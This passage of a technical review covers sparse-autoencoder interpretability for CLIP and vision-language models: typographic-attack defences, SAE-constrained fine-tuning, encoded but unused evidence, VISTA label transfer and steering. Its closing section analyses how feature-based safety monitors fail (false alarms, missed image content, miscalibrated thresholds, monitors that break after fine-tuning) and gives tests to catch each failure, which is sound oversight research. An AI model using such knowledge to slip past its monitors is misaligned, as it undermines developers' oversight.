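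The clearest effect was on pictures with written words that mislead CLIP, like the "iPod" label on the apple. The researchers compared activations on the same pictures with and without added writing, then removed 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary. On three collections of such pictures, accuracy rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Another defence, which inserts a learned token before each class name, scored 73%, 66% and 83%. The SAE alone beat it on only the second collection, by one point, so the paper's claim to the best published result holds for the SAE alone only there. Both defences together scored 73%, 67% and 88%.

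This is good evidence that a description can predict an effect, partly because it came from a controlled comparison instead of a grid of top-activating images. But it describes the 495 features as a group, and some of them may have contributed nothing.

### Fine-tuning CLIP with a fixed dictionary

Fine-tuning a model for a new task can change what its features represent. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, used an SAE to limit this. They trained it on the original CLIP, froze it, and added two penalties to the classification loss:

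$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_1 \lVert \Delta r - W_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta z \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{n}\sum_{k:\ z_k^0 = 0} |z_k|$$

$\Delta r$ is the change in a picture's embedding, $\Delta z$ is the change in its feature activations, $z_k^0$ is feature $k$'s original activation, and $n$ is the number of features. The first penalty discourages changes that the dictionary cannot express. The second discourages activating features that were inactive for that picture before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning mainly changes the strengths of features that were already active.

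The table compares this method, SAE-FT, with ordinary fine-tuning and with a plain penalty on any change in the embedding. Shifted accuracy is the average accuracy over four altered or harder versions of ImageNet. The values in the last two columns come from applying the original SAE to the fine-tuned model.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Active features kept | Unexplained variance |
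|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3% | 59.5% | 100% | 0.22 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 19% | 1.28 |
| Plain penalty | 82.8% | 64.5% | 67% | 0.23 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% | 78% | 0.25 |

Nearly all the improvement in accuracy comes from limiting change of any kind, and Morelli's team call SAE-FT's gain over direct penalties marginal. On photographs from wildlife cameras, SAE-FT scored 38.1 under changed conditions, compared with 34.7 for the plain penalty, but its results had a standard deviation of 1.6 points over three runs. On satellite images the two methods tied. SAE-FT kept more of the original features, but its training directly penalised adding new ones.

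Morelli's team argue that the method makes fine-tuning easier to interpret. In one example, the original CLIP mistook a pirate ship for a schooner, and its most active feature was associated with schooners. After fine-tuning, a pirate-ship feature was the most active and the model answered correctly. The change in features may have corrected the answer, but the evidence is again only a correlation. Returning the two features to their original strengths would show whether the mistake comes back.

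### Information that the model encodes but does not use

*Encoded but Unused* measures how often a generative VLM gives a wrong answer even though its image tokens contain the right one. The researchers tested LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 6,074 photographs. The questions were about an object's colour, material or shape, and the possible answers came from a fixed list.

The researchers checked for the right answer with a probe based on the logit lens. For each image token on the object, the probe computes the share of competing words that rank below the right one. If a car is red and "red" outranks eight of ten other colours, the score is 0.8. A simple classifier combines the scores from all layers and predicts whether the evidence is present. A second probe uses attention to check whether the model has located the object. Together, the two probes separated annotated attributes from wrong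 ones with an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one.

The probes found the required evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because probes make mistakes, the researchers also derived bounds. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors in which the evidence is present, $m$ the share in which the probes find none, and $q$ the probability that they find none when it really is absent. Errors without evidence alone contribute $q(1-\mu)$ to $m$, so

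$$m \geq q(1 - \mu), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \mu \geq 1 - \frac{m}{q}$$

Nobody can measure $q$ directly, so the researchers added noise to the object in each picture and used the share of noisy pictures in which the probes found no evidence. This gave lower bounds of 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. For LLaVA, $m$ is 15.6%, which implies a $q$ of about 69%.

The lower bound depends on the accuracy of this estimate. The probes could detect evidence that isn't there. For example, tokens showing a tyre might rank "rubber" highly just because tyres are usually rubber. If $q$ were really 40%, LLaVA's lower bound would fall to 61%. The upper bound comes from pictures in which everything except the object is blurred, and it rules out very little. In one set of LLaVA results, blurring raised detection only from 86.5% to 88.8%, which puts the upper bound at about 97%.

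Some of the errors may also be harmless. The answer key for shapes counts octagonal and diamond-shaped objects as "triangular", so calling a stop sign "round" is no less accurate than the key's answer. The probes can also accept the right answer even if the model's wrong answer has more support in the image tokens.

To get causal evidence, the researchers multiplied the weight of attention from the question to the object's image tokens by about seven. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others, but it also made 4.7% of the correct answers wrong. The higher correction rate for errors with evidence supports the diagnosis that the models had evidence they didn't use, although three quarters of those errors remained. Unused evidence is probably a common source of error for simple questions in these two models, but its exact share is uncertain.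 The model may therefore not answer "red" even when an image token is correctly labeled "red".

### Do labels learned from text hold for images?

Training a separate SAE for images means labelling thousands of new features, so reusing labels from text would save work. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic trained SAEs only on Claude 3 Sonnet's activations for text, but some of the features also responded to pictures. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to photographs of the bridge, and one for software backdoors responded to pictures of devices with hidden cameras. The backdoor example shows that a label can carry over to images and still be too narrow, because the feature seems to represent something like hidden access. These examples are encouraging, but they don't show how many text features work for images.

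Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained image tokens to fit a language model's existing text features. Their method, VISTA, joins a frozen vision encoder to a frozen language model with a linear connector. Besides the usual loss on the text, the connector has to keep the reconstruction error of the text SAEs low:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M}\lVert \text{SAE}_l(h_l) - h_l \rVert^2$$

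$h_l$ is an image token at layer $l$, and $M$ contains the first five layers. The SAEs stay fixed, and their features already have published labels.

A language model then judged whether at least one of the labels of a picture's three most active features described something in it. With DINOv2 as the vision encoder and the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, the extra training loss roughly tripled the share of matches, to about 63%. The share was 58% on sketches, paintings and other unfamiliar kinds of picture. Even after training for this purpose, all three labels failed in more than a third of cases. On ordinary benchmarks, scores fell slightly for the smallest Gemma model and mostly rose for LLaMA 3.1.

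Without the extra loss, image tokens in Gemma fit the text SAEs only in late layers, as Venhoff and colleagues had found, and image tokens in LLaMA 3.1 didn't fit them at any layer. We therefore can't assume that text labels hold for image tokens in an unmodified VLM.

### Why DINOv2 did better than CLIP

Localised steering requires a feature to be active on the right patches. For features whose labels matched an object in the picture, Kravets's team checked whether the most active image token lay inside the object's bounding box. With the smallest Gemma model, the token was inside the box in 92.7% of cases for DINOv2, 70.2% for I-JEPA (an encoder trained to predict the representations of hidden parts of a picture) and 20.1% for CLIP.

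The proposed explanation is that DINOv2's training objective encourages each patch vector to keep its local content, while CLIP's does not. A CLIP token on an empty wall can therefore carry information about a cat elsewhere in the image. But the encoder doesn't fully explain the result, because CLIP's score rose to 64.2% with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

The researchers tested whether the text labels predict effects by adding text-feature directions to the image tokens inside an object's box, or subtracting them. The table shows results for 100 pictures, again with the smallest Gemma model. "Clean" means the edit succeeded and the description contained no invented details.

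| Method | Removal: clean / invented details / failed | Replacement: clean / invented details / failed |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA with DINOv2 | 47 / 49 / 4 | 59 / 28 / 13 |
| VISTA with CLIP | 18 / 4 / 78 | 7 / 4 / 89 |
| DINOv2 without the SAE loss | 10 / 2 / 88 | 3 / 0 / 97 |
| SAE on CLIP's summary vectors | 11 / 84 / 5 | 8 / 49 / 43 |
| SAE on CLIP's patch vectors | 5 / 55 / 40 | 34 / 31 / 35 |

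The paper reports that VISTA improves removal scores by 35% and replacement scores by 47% over the best vision-only methods. An edit scores two points if it is clean and one if it has invented details. The percentages compare VISTA on DINOv2 with methods on CLIP. With CLIP, VISTA does worse than both of those methods, so the gain depends on the encoder as well as the text features.

Replacement is stronger evidence than removal because the model has to mention the particular object that the label names. Removal only requires the old word to disappear, and afterward the model's descriptions of about half the pictures included invented details. When the researchers removed a cat from a couch, the model described a person in a white shirt and a red scarf. When they removed a bird, it described a fish hanging from a branch.

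The failure without the SAE loss suggests that text directions have little influence on ordinary image tokens, but vector length may explain part of the failure. The researchers used the same steering coefficient throughout, and a vector of fixed size changes the direction of a long image token less than that of a short one. Scaling the coefficient to each token's length would make the comparison fairer.

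### Steering vectors from text

Other methods do use directions from text to steer VLMs on image tasks. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) derives vectors from the text-only language model inside a VLM. Its best method, mean shift, raised accuracy by up to 7.3% on questions about spatial relations and up to 3.3% on counting. However, the vectors might improve how the model handles the question instead of changing what its image tokens represent.

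*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) tests whether steering vectors transfer from text to images and from images to text. It derives vectors from pairs of inputs that differ in one respect and adds them to tokens of the other modality. Transferred vectors needed greater strength than vectors used within one modality, and beyond a certain range the text became incoherent or the images broke down. Since side effects grow with strength, transfer that occurs only at high strength is weaker evidence of a shared meaning.

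There is little evidence on safety-relevant features with image inputs. When Kravets's team added a "danger" direction to the image tokens of a dog, the model switched from saying the dog was safe to approach to saying it wasn't. This is only one example, and the question was yes-or-no, so a general bias towards "no" could explain the change. VISTA's language models have at most 9 billion parameters, and the result on Claude 3 Sonnet dates from 2024, so neither shows how well text labels work for images in current frontier models.

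### What this means for monitoring

A developer could monitor a model by raising an alarm whenever a feature labelled "weapon" or "deception" becomes active. A label that is wrong, or accurate only for text, could cause several kinds of error.

| Error | Example | Test that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A "software backdoor" feature responds to a hidden camera | Check a random sample of images at every activation level |
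| Missed content | A "weapon" feature responds to the word but not to photographs | Measure detection separately on matching images and texts |
| Confusion with writing | The feature responds to a sign that says "gun" | Compare pictures of the object with pictures of its name |
| Wrong location | The feature is active on the wall behind the object | Edit or replace the object and see whether the activation changes |
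| No influence on the output | The image tokens encode "red" but the model answers "green" | Ablate the feature and compare with random directions |
| Backup routes | Blocking one feature leaves the behaviour unchanged | Ablate groups of features and measure the behaviour itself |

False alarms matter most when the content being monitored is rare. Suppose 100 of a million pictures show a weapon, and a feature is active for 90 of them and for 1% of the rest. A monitor that flags every picture where the feature is active would raise about 10,000 alarms, and fewer than 1% would be correct. Features are usually labelled by looking at the pictures that activate them most. The top 20 might all show weapons, so this method would not reveal the problem.

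The alarm threshold also needs to be calibrated separately for images, because image token sequences are usually longer and a feature that transfers only weakly from text to images could stay below a threshold set on text.

Which tests a feature needs depends on its use. A monitor that only has to detect weapons in pictures can use a feature that detects them reliably, even if that feature has no influence on the output. But if the developer wants to know why the model gave an answer, or to prevent a behaviour by suppressing a feature, the evidence has to include ablation. Ablation results apply only to the SAE tested, because ablating the corresponding feature in an SAE trained with another seed often doesn't have the same effect.

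A monitor can also stop working when the model changes. After ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP, only 19% of the active features stayed the same under the original SAE, and its reconstructions were worse than predicting zero. The old labels would still appear next to the activations, with no warning that they no longer applied. Developers would have to measure the SAE's reconstruction error and repeat the tests after every update. They would need the tests even if the error were low, because under the plain penalty a third of the active features changed while the error hardly did.
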